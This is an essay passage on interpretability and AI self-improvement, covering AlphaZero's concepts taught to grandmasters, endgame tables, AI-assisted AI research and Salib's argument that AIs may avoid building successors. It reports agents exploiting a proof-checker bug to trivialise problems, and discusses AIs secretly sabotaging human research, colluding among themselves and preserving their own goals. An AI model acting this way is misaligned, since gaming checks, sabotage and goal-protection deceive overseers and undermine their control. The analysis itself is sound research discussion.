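Keeping the sum of absolute values small sets most entries of v to zero, so the direction uses only a few of the activations. An all-zero v also satisfies the printed formula, so the team's program presumably required a minimum gap between the two sides. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

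The preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a check using chess themes people had already labelled. Shifting AlphaZero's activations slightly in the direction associated with a theme made it solve more puzzles on that theme, which suggests the network uses such directions when it chooses moves.

The team looked for advanced ideas in positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it chose different moves. It then filtered the resulting directions in two ways.

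- **Can another network learn it?** The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. The team trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Is it new to human play?** The team tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's own games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. It kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%.

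Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. Many of the rejected candidates may have represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so they weren't necessarily too hard for people. The student network was as large as its teacher but had trained for less time. The first filter therefore shows that an idea can pass between networks of equal capacity, but it doesn't show whether people can learn it.

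### Five hours of puzzles

The preprint names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked at home on three or four concepts, which differed from player to player.

1. For two hours, they chose moves in four positions per concept and wrote down their reasoning.
2. For one hour, they studied AlphaZero's best lines in the same positions. Nobody told them what the concepts were.
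3. For another two hours, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave a wrong reason for it.

| Player | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
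| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

(Schut and colleagues give player 4's gain as 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16. They don't reveal which player got which score.)

In one of the positions, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king. AlphaZero pulls the queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Most players would continue the attack. In another position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero takes two moves to get the bishop there, because the detour provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's king and makes a later queen sacrifice work. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four positions before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

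### What four players can show

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses averaging 0.85 would give a standard error of at least 0.3. The overall gain is probably still too large to be luck, but the gains of individual players are less certain, since Player 4, for example, solved only one more position than before.

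The bigger problem is that the study had no control group for the players. After an hour with AlphaZero's answers, a player knows that the expected move is often quiet and surprising, and could look for such moves without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gain, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions and then taken the same test. The team made this comparison for the student network but not for the players, and describes the human results as a proof of concept.

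The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero, whose moves aren't always the best ones to play against people. In one drawn position, AlphaZero chose a move that forces the draw at once. A grandmaster pointed out that other moves also draw but give the opponent a chance to go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "Practically definitely a wrong move". In the final round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, which counted as a failure even if they had partly learned the idea.

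The study is therefore fairly good evidence that top players can learn to find more of AlphaZero's moves within a few hours, and weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts. Either way, their capacity didn't change. They had new examples, and decades of training that let them use those examples. Knowing Fourier analysis had similarly helped the people who decoded the addition network. The team chose champions because it expected the new ideas to be just beyond what they already knew. A beginner would probably learn very little from the same lesson.

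The players did not learn to calculate as well as AlphaZero. In one position, AlphaZero keeps the queens on the board even though Black seems to get a dangerous attack, because it has found a tactical reply several moves later. A player can learn to consider such a move, but needs to calculate almost as well as AlphaZero to know when it is safe.

### Using an idea without being able to state it

The players used ideas that nobody had put into words. The method produces a direction and a set of example positions, but no description. The team describes the concept behind the queen's retreat as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warns that such labels oversimplify. It also found that the concept behind the bishop's detour is statistically related to familiar ones, such as gaining space, which is a clue to its meaning, but a player couldn't work out what to do from that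 alone.

Native speakers similarly follow grammar rules they can't state. Conversely, someone could memorise the sentence about manoeuvres and still not recognise a position that calls for one.

Both abilities are different from understanding AlphaZero's network. The players saw chess moves but no activations. Neither they nor the researchers learned how the network computes these directions from the board, or how it combines them with everything else to choose a move. In terms of D(u, t), the players' target was chess, which they learned from AlphaZero.

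### Perfect play without a plan

The team excluded positions with a solution in an endgame table, and these tables are the best reason to doubt that everything a strong system computes can be taught. An endgame table covers every legal position with a few given pieces and lists the result of perfect play. Friedel, in *Perfect endgame play, longest direct mate*, describes the first, which Ken Thompson computed in the early 1980s for queen against rook. The method works backwards from checkmate:

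1. Mark every position in which Black is checkmated.
2. Mark every position in which White can move to a marked position.
3. Mark every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to marked positions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new positions get a mark.

The round in which a position gets its mark shows how far it is from mate. White wins by always choosing the move that leads to mate soonest.

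Some of these wins are extremely long. The longest with five pieces, including the kings, takes 115 moves, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* describes a 262-move win with rook and knight against two knights. The title gives the number of positions in this ending with White to move, and White wins about 70% of them. To people who play through such a win, the pieces seem to wander without a plan for most of it.

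A short program can build an endgame table, so the table has low Kolmogorov complexity despite its size. Each move in it is fully justified because no other move forces mate sooner. But that justification depends on an enormous number of other positions, and it doesn't help a player without the table. A useful explanation would be a set of rules much shorter than the table that still told the player what to do. If no such rules exist, even a far more capable mind would have to look the move up or search for it. It could search faster than a person but would have no insight to teach.

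Nobody has proved that such rules don't exist, and a baffling ending may turn out to have a method. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales (Material)* describes how Peter Leko, who later challenged for the world championship, was sure as a boy that he could win a certain ending against the computer, but failed. He worked out the strategy in his head that night and won the next morning with flawless play. Players also don't need perfect play, which treats a mate in 201 moves as a mistake when there is one in 200. Rules that win a little more slowly might be much shorter.

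### Explanations in words, and ten years of Go

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked eight language models why the chess program Stockfish rates one move above another. The models had to answer with motifs, which are yes-or-no tests such as "the player to move is ahead in material". A good motif should be true in positions that follow from the better move and false in those that follow from the worse one. It should also be false in positions where the player started with the better move but later threw the advantage away. Press and Golubev tested each motif on eight unseen positions of each kind and scored it by the lowest of the three accuracies.

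When the models answered directly, they averaged 0.079. Many of their motifs described accidental details, such as a pawn on a particular square. In a second method, each model first built a collection of motifs that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and a program then picked those that fitted the case. This raised the average to 0.235. Anthropic's Fable 5 had the lowest score when it answered directly (0.031) and the highest with the second method (0.296), so the method mattered more than the model. Even 0.296 is low, since choosing each motif's answers by coin toss would average about 0.35.

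Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred the second in 59.9% of cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. Press and Golubev didn't test whether anyone played better after reading the explanations.

Go players have had longer to learn from a superhuman program. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly with a move that its makers thought a human would play once in 10,000 games. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that human players had since improved by breaking with traditional strategies.

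*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures "tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when the fates of many groups of stones depend on one another. It peaked in the years after AlphaGo's victory and has stayed high, close to the level in games by the superhuman program Leela Zero. But the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, and there is no comparison group of professionals who never trained with AI. High tension isn't a sign of skill by itself, because random moves produce even more of it. The professionals' error rate climbs as fights accumulate during a game, while strong programs seem to keep theirs low. This fits the chess results, in which players picked up some of AlphaZero's ideas but not its ability to calculate.

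### Passing understanding on

Researchers had to extract AlphaZero's ideas, test them on another network and choose the examples for the grandmasters. A more capable AI that had worked out how a network functions could do all this itself and also answer questions. Schut and colleagues suggest a similar exchange for chess, in which players would try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejected them.

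Following an explanation is often much easier than finding one. Anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow Nanda and colleagues' explanation of the addition network, though it took them much longer to work out. If an AI found an equally short explanation of ARC's 432-weight network, people could probably learn and check it even though they had failed to find it themselves.

Some people who discuss superintelligence online go further and argue that people today could learn a great deal from a far more capable AI that wanted to explain itself, just as someone from the sixteenth century could learn how a nuclear bomb works from the right textbooks. Others reply that this argument is circular because it assumes the AI's knowledge can be broken into steps a person can follow. Physics can be broken down this way, but perfect play in a long chess endgame may not be.

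A network could also fall somewhere in between. Suppose its shortest adequate explanation consists of a million rules that all affect one another. An AI with a large enough memory might hold them all in mind and see how they work together. People could learn and check any one rule, but they couldn't follow the whole explanation, however well the AI taught them. How much the AI could teach people would depend on the network as well as on how well the AI teaches.

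## A hypothetical AGI that cannot read its own weights

An AI must understand a network before it can explain it to people. Suppose an AGI is as good as skilled researchers in fields other than interpretability, from chemistry to software engineering. It has a complete copy of its weights, tools for reading and altering its activations, and enough computing power to run a thousand copies of itself. After a long and serious attempt to understand its own network, it still knows only about as much about it as human interpretability researchers do.

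An AGI that cannot read its own weights could still label many features, explain a few mechanisms, and predict its answer to a question by asking a copy of itself. But it couldn't give a short, true account of most of its behaviour, improve a chosen part of its reasoning by editing the weights, or guarantee that it would never do a certain thing. An AGI could well have this gap, because interpretability offers little quick feedback.

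### What the failure would be evidence for

This AGI is only about as capable as the people who have already failed to understand neural networks. Its failure to read its own weights therefore doesn't show whether a more capable mind would succeed.

A thousand copies of the AGI could read through even a trillion weights within days. If they still couldn't understand those weights, that would count against the idea that people fail simply because they read too slowly or because too few of them work on the problem.

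Other explanations would remain. The network may have no short explanation, or the AGI may have asked questions that no feasible algorithm can answer. It may also have stopped too soon or used poor methods, as happened when Jonas and Kording applied the tools of neuroscience to a microprocessor. Or it may share some human limits, because it learned most of its concepts from human writing.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of how AI might progress beyond the human level, discusses a strong version of this last idea, which it calls the "abstraction barrier". Its example is a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton or later. That model would very probably not arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. Interpretability may face a similar barrier. Fourier analysis was already in textbooks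 when people used it to decode the addition network, but understanding a language model may require an idea that has not been developed yet.

Nobody knows how high this barrier is. The same survey cites AlphaEvolve, which has found new mathematical constructions by having a language model propose programs and a search keep the best ones. AlphaZero also formed chess concepts without studying human games. But both systems could immediately check whether an idea worked.

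### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule can show how much the failure should change someone's mind. Let N be the hypothesis that no feasible mind could understand the network, and H the hypothesis that only human limits make it hard. Suppose someone starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. After the AGI fails,

P(N | failure) = P(failure | N) × 0.5 / [P(failure | N) × 0.5 + P(failure | H) × 0.5]

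If N is true, the AGI should almost certainly fail. Suppose the probability of failure is 0.95, with the other 0.05 covering the chance that it produces a wrong explanation that everyone accepts. If H is true, the AGI might still fail through bad luck or lack of time, so suppose that probability is 0.3. If N and H were equally likely beforehand, the probability of N after a failure is 0.475 / 0.625 = 0.76.

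If the AGI learned its concepts from people, however, it probably inherited some of their limits, so it would be likely to fail under H as well. Raising the probability of failure under H from 0.3 to 0.7 gives a posterior of 0.475 / 0.825, or about 0.58, only slightly above the prior of 0.5.

| Chance of failure if only human limits are to blame | Probability of N after a failure | Probability of N after a success |
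|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

In both cases, a success would be much more informative than a failure, because one good explanation would show that a feasible mind can find it, while a failure could have many causes.

The calculation also leaves out an important third hypothesis, M, that a much more capable mind could understand the network but one near the human level could not. Under M the AGI should fail about as often as under N, so its failure doesn't help distinguish the two. If all three hypotheses start at one third and H predicts failure with probability 0.3, the failure raises N and M to 0.43 each and lowers H to 0.14. The failure is therefore very weak evidence about whether a far more capable mind would find networks clear.

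Repeating the test would help only if the new attempt were independent. If a second AGI, trained separately and on different material, also failed, the 0.76 in the simpler calculation would rise to 0.91. A thousand copies of the first AGI wouldn't have this effect, because they would all miss the same things.

People could learn more by watching how the AGI fails. If its explanations kept improving as it worked, it probably needed more time. It could also try networks with a deliberately planted mechanism of about the right difficulty. If it decoded the planted mechanisms but not its own network, people would have more reason to blame the network. If it missed the planted mechanisms too, its methods would more likely be the problem.

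### Improving without understanding

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines. People now call this recursive self-improvement, and often picture an AI that opens its own code or weights and rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the AI doesn't have to do this, because the improvement can come from a research operation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, as long as each round makes the next easier.

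If the AGI can't read its weights, it can't improve its reasoning by finding and correcting a faulty mechanism, but it could still try other ways.

| Method | What the AGI would do | Does it need to understand its weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | Find a mechanism in its weights and rewrite it | Yes |
| New training runs | Train a new network with a better design or training procedure | No |
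| Better data | Produce worked solutions, simulations or practice tasks to train on | No |
| Faster code and hardware | Train and run networks more cheaply | No |
| Division of labour | Let its copies specialise and share their results | No |

AlphaZero shows how an AI can improve through data alone. Training adjusts its network to suggest the moves that its search found, which makes the next search better. Repeating this took AlphaZero from random play to superhuman play without anyone needing to know what any weight meant.

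People have built every large language model in much the same way. They choose a design, train it, measure the result, and keep the changes that help. An AGI as good as they are could do this too. (It might choose not to if it couldn't trust the result, as *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues.)

This way of working depends on good measurements. An engineer who understands a mechanism can predict whether a change will help, but an AGI that doesn't has to try the change and score it. *From AGI to ASI* warns that improvement could stall, or go in a bad direction, if nobody can build tests that keep up with it. In one study it describes, a group of AI agents had to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly to others, though some agents objected and eventually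 organised a boycott. An AGI that kept whichever new network scored highest could similarly end up with the one best at exploiting the test.

Training is also slow. A large training run can take months, whereas an AGI that understood its weights might correct a mechanism in minutes. This matters for the most extreme forecasts, in which capabilities grow without limit in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such growth requires the time for each round of improvement to fall rapidly towards zero.

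If the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the rounds take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. The total never exceeds 24 months, so in theory an unlimited number of rounds would fit into two years. But if training a new network always takes at least two months, there can be at most six rounds a year from the fourth round onwards. Progress could still be very fast, and could keep accelerating if each round brought a larger gain, but it couldn't become infinite at a particular date.

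### What AIs already contribute

AIs already do much of the work of building new AIs without understanding their own weights. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives figures from inside the company.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | It counts lines, not their value |
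| Average speed-up when Claude rewrites code that trains a small model | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) | It depends on how slow the original code was |
| How often Claude proposes a better next step than a researcher did | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | The test used only moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

For comparison, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training code four times as fast. The third measure covers 129 moments in real research sessions. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had already chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time.

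Anthropic also had agents work on the open research problem of how far a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at deciding which problems are worth working on.

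By September, Anthropic was reporting that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In its own post, Anthropic puts the share at under 1% in February. It also notes that its own models made the ratings and that Claude does this work under human supervision.

These figures all come from a company describing its own product. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AIs can do, published an outside study based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. As The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute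 as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI.

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* attributes around 80% of the acceleration to AI, an estimate METR considers very uncertain. The index behind these numbers covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so readers have to take more on trust than usual. Staff mainly use the models as assistants. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

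In these accounts, Claude wrote code, ran experiments and compared results, as human engineers did before it, and none of this work required it to be able to read its own network.

### Whether the gains sustain themselves

An AI that speeds up research won't necessarily set off an ever-faster series of improvements. I. J. Good thought that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't follow, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the AI's ability to find them.

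They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed the same. Their answer is a product of three numbers:

r × e × s > 1

- r is how much algorithms improve in response to more research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so the team sets r at 1.
- e is the proportional increase in research effort when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built from many benchmarks.
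- s is how many points a model gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The estimate is 6.5.

The condition holds if e is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make research more than about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with Claude. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

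With that figure, each round of feedback would be smaller than the last. Suppose a discovery makes algorithms 2.7 times as efficient. The resulting better models would speed up research enough for a further gain of about 1.8 times, followed by rounds of 1.4 and 1.2. All the rounds together would multiply efficiency by about 10 before the effect ran out. At 15% per point, every round would be as large as the first.

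The team stresses that the calculation is rough. Staff probably overestimate how much faster they work, which would make the true figure lower than 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent points may correspond to larger gains than early ones. According to The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If those reports were accurate and applied to research as a whole, the doubling would exceed the threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. Neither assumption is safe, and faster staff don't speed up research by the same factor because much of it consists of waiting for experiments.

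Experiments could be a serious bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's power effectively can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Two of these researchers nevertheless write in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any one bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

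An AGI's inability to read its own weights would be another constraint of this kind. It would remove a possible source of fast improvements, but the model doesn't include that source. All three numbers come from research in which nobody understood the weights, so if the condition were met in practice, AIs that understand their own weights as little as today's do could meet it.

### An AGI that can read its network

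The post *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* considers the opposite hypothetical. Its author published it soon after OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, and feared where such work might lead.

1. An AGI becomes good enough at interpretability to write down the algorithms that its network carries out.
2. It replaces some or all of the network with ordinary code that does the same things.
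3. Code is easier to reason about than weights, so the AGI finds improvements by thinking, without any training runs.
4. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next one.

An AGI that got this far would need only its weights and "pen and paper", so a shortage of chips or training data would no longer limit it. It would need to be able to rewrite only the parts of the network that matter most for its reasoning. The author expects that the goals people had trained into it would not survive the process, and concludes that laboratories should never let an AGI study its own weights.

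The author's main example is the addition network. Anyone who worked out what its circles and cosines do could replace them all with a few lines of faster code. The author thinks much of a language model may be similar. Unlike a designer, training can reach only algorithms that it can approach through small, useful steps, just as evolution never produced steel bones, although they would be stronger.

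This is a real advantage of understanding, and it would remove the two-month minimum in the earlier example. The author acknowledges the argument's assumptions and says the shakiest is that the extracted algorithms would run efficiently on available hardware. It is shaky because chips are already extremely good at multiplying matrices.

### Thinking that doesn't reduce to a few lines of code

A commenter with a couple of decades of experience with neural networks replied that addition is a misleading example because it is an extreme case, and most thinking is closer to the opposite extreme. When people plan, for instance, they may search through possible actions and their consequences. A programmer can write that search in a few lines, but it works well only with good guesses about which actions are relevant and how promising each one is. Those guesses depend on a huge number of learned associations.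 The commenter expects that no short program could replace the networks that make those guesses.

The author answered that nobody has looked very hard for such programs, and asked for an example of an algorithm that works best inside a network. The commenter pointed to vision and walking, which are easy for people but have always been hard to program. Neither side could prove its case, but the commenter's seems stronger for language, which depends on so many facts that don't follow from any rule. The author also suggested that any network could be written out as one large mathematical formula, which is true, but a formula with billions of learned numbers would be no easier to read than the weights.

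An AGI's speedup would depend on how much of its network reduces to short code. If code that took no time to run replaced a tenth of the network's computation, the AGI would run only about 1.1 times as fast, because the other nine tenths would take as long as before. Replacing nine tenths would make it 10 times as fast. The parts that reduce most easily may be the least valuable to replace, because language models can already use a calculator or write a program for exact arithmetic without understanding their own weights.

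The commenter also objected that fixed code can't easily keep learning. The author replied that rewriting what a network has learned is different from replacing how it learns, and that better ways of learning may exist too. An AGI could also keep the original network for learning and use the code for speed, though it would have to decode the network again after each round of training.

Another commenter doubted that a network could interpret itself at all. The commenter thought that, because of superposition, interpreting a network would take a larger network, and interpreting that one would take a still larger one. The author replied that the AGI could study one part at a time. But the AGI in the first hypothetical could do that too and still failed, so the author's reply requires networks to be more separable than that hypothetical supposes.

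### Building something easier to read

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AIs that keep getting smarter will eventually be able to change themselves freely. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they acknowledge that today's AIs understand their weights no better than people understand their own neurons. But they say a smarter AI might learn to understand and edit its weights, or might work out how to build a much more comprehensible AI. They don't explain how either would work.

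Under the second possibility, the AGI could replace its network without learning to read its weights. People who can't follow a badly written program sometimes replace it with a clearer one that does the same job. An AGI could likewise use its opaque network to design a system with separate parts and readable concepts, test it against the old one, and continue from there. Guide Labs took a small step in this direction with Steerling's named concepts.

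An AGI that never learns to read its own weights might still build an AI that understands itself, if readable systems can be as capable as opaque ones. Otherwise, an AGI that insisted on readability would have to accept a weaker system.

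## Whether such an AGI would build a successor, and whether people could rely on it

An AGI that can't read its own weights could still train a more capable AI, as people do, but it might decide not to. Someone who trains a network that nobody can read doesn't know what it will try to achieve. This worries people who build AIs, and an AGI would have the same reason to worry about its successor.

### An AI's reasons to fear a better AI

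Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals that its maker intends. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that if alignment is hard, an AI about as intelligent as a person will realise that an improved version of itself might have different goals, and it won't build one unless it can rule that out. The piece appeared as a forum post and working paper in 2023, and the Institute for Law and AI reposted it in August 2026. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, another forum post from 2023, makes essentially the same argument in two paragraphs.

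Salib starts from three premises that others use to argue that AI threatens people:

1. A system can combine any level of ability with any goal.
2. Some aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any goal. A capable system with different goals is therefore a dangerous rival.
3. It is hard to give a system the goals you intend.

None of these premises depends on who builds the system. If they give people a reason to fear a more capable AI, they give an AI the same reason. (Salib uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, so the argument doesn't require an AI to have feelings.)

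An AI, unlike a person, could train its successor with the same objective function, the formula that scored its own behaviour in training, but the two AIs' goals could still conflict. Salib imagines an AI that was rewarded for making paper clips. If the formula gives the successor credit only for its own paper clips, the two AIs will compete for metal. Even if they share a single score, they may have different goals, because an AI may learn to value something that merely went along with a high score. Suppose the first AI learned to value bending metal into clips. Its successor might find that casting them is faster, and learn to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would see it as a failure that wastes metal.

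Salib cites a real example of this kind of mistake. An AI in a simulated world earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key let it open more chests. When researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

### Reading a successor's goals

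An AI's objective function is easy to read and copy, but the goals it actually learned are somewhere in its weights. Salib concludes that the AI could reliably pass those goals on to a successor only if it could first interpret them fully. It would also have to read the successor's weights to check that the goals matched.

An AGI that could do both would face much less risk, even if it couldn't control which goals training produced. Suppose one training run in 20 gives a successor with the right goals. An AGI that could recognise those goals would need 20 runs on average, and could delete the failures before they did anything. If it had to pick a successor blindly, it would choose wrongly 95% of the time. Some risk would remain in either case, because the successor's goals might change as it learned. But better interpretability would weaken one of the AGI's main reasons for not building a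 successor.

### Three abilities in six orders

According to Salib, an AI's decision whether to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. The abilities could appear in six different orders.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people | Danger if this order were likely |
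|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves without pausing | High | Low |
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Waits until it can do both | Low | Low |
| Recognise risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low | Low |
| Align, recognise risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |
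| Align, improve, recognise risk | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely, because AIs will probably acquire the easier abilities first. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, a few can build better AIs, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

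An AGI that finds networks opaque can follow Salib's argument and train a better network, but it can't check the new network's goals by reading its weights. Salib thinks people would have a real chance of solving alignment first, since the problem would be about as hard for them as for the AI. But an AGI that can run a thousand copies of itself would have a large advantage if solving alignment only takes more hours of work. If the copies have already tried and failed to read their own weights, the AGI could put off building a successor for a long time.

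According to the last column of the table, several dangerous orders would be good news if they were likely. Salib argues that alignment would then have to be easy, so people would probably solve it soon. One critic objected that an AI that has solved alignment for its own purposes can make a successor loyal to itself, which gives people no protection. Both points can be true, because an easy solution would help people only if they found and used it before a hostile AI did.

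### Improvements that leave the goals alone

Other critics pointed out that an AI can become much more powerful without training a new mind or changing the weights that contain its goals. It can move to faster chips, run more copies of itself, or train narrow systems to use as tools.

Salib replies that even these steps carry some risk. If an AI wants to bend metal *itself*, an exact copy will want to do the bending too, so the two become rivals. Large groups, such as governments and companies, also tend to behave in ways their members didn't intend. A mind sped up thousands of times faces different choices and may develop different priorities. But in the discussion of his post, he agreed that a small increase in speed probably wouldn't change an AI's goals. He expects improvements of this kind to bring smaller gains than more radical changes.

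One critic suggested deleting each copy of the AI as soon as it finishes its task, before its goals can drift. This would remove most of the risk from copying, and it doesn't require the AI to understand its own weights. The objection therefore refutes the broad claim that an AI wouldn't want to improve itself at all, but not the narrower claim that it would hesitate to train a successor.

An AI could also change itself in small steps, keep backups, and undo any step that altered its goals. Salib answers that an AI with altered goals wouldn't want to undo the change. The AI could avoid this problem by leaving an unchanged copy in charge to test each new version in isolation before releasing it. But if the copy can't understand the new version's weights, it has to judge by behaviour and could miss a change. If each step had a 1% chance of changing the goals undetected, the AI would keep its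 goals through 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

Some critics also think that simple goals are easier to preserve than complicated ones. An AI that only wants paper clips might improve itself confidently, while one that cares about everything people care about would have to be cautious. The more dangerous AI would then improve faster. A defender of Salib's argument doubted that the number of things an AI values makes much difference, because the main difficulty is getting any intended goal into a network at all. The paper-clip example supports this, since even that simple goal turned into a preference for bending. Still, a simple goal is probably easier to test for. The critics' objection also assumes that the AI knows its goals, but an AGI that can't read its own weights may not know whether its goals are simple.

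### Successors that get built anyway

Even an AI that doesn't trust its successor might build one if waiting seems worse. Suppose it values the future at 1 if the successor shares its goals, at 0 if the successor doesn't, and at s if nobody builds a successor. If p is the probability that the goals will match, it should build one when

p > s.

An AI with secure control over its future might set s, the value of waiting, at 0.8, so it would have to be more than 80% sure that a successor would share its goals before building one. But suppose there is a probability q that someone else will soon build a more capable AI that ignores the first AI's goals. Waiting is then worth only (1 − q)s. If q is 0.75, waiting is worth 0.2, so building a successor with a 30% chance of sharing its goals would be better than waiting. These numbers are invented, but the threat is realistic because, as Salib notes,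 people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

Salib answers that AIs might agree among themselves not to build successors. At first, only a few AIs may be able to build one, and they might be able to prove their intentions by showing one another their code. But Salib acknowledges in a footnote that showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it. AGIs that find networks opaque couldn't verify one another's promises this way, although exact copies could still expect each other to make the same choice. Salib also suggests that AIs might sabotage human research, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs, but people would have little reason to feel safe if AIs were secretly doing this.

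The decision may not be up to the AI, because companies already use their models to help build the next ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet's task was to improve the model's behaviour rather than its capability, but it still helped train a more capable AI because its developers told it to.

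Some AIs may also not care whether their goals survive. Defenders of Salib's argument say that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve it, because an AI that came to want something else would stop pursuing the original goal. Critics reply that this assumes the AI has lasting goals. A language model asked to speed up some code usually checks that the new code gives the same results, without considering whether someone will use it to train a rival. And even if 99 AIs out of 100 refuse to build a successor, the remaining one may build it because it doesn't care whether its goals survive or because it wrongly trusts the successor.

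Salib's defenders can fairly answer that the usual arguments for an AI catastrophe also assume lasting goals, so anyone who rejects that assumption in Salib's argument must also reject it in those. But this answer doesn't support the prediction that progress will pause. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expects AIs to improve themselves once they can, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. It adds that an AI might even prefer to change its goals after thinking about them, for example by replacing a drive like curiosity with a more efficient way of calculating what information is worth.

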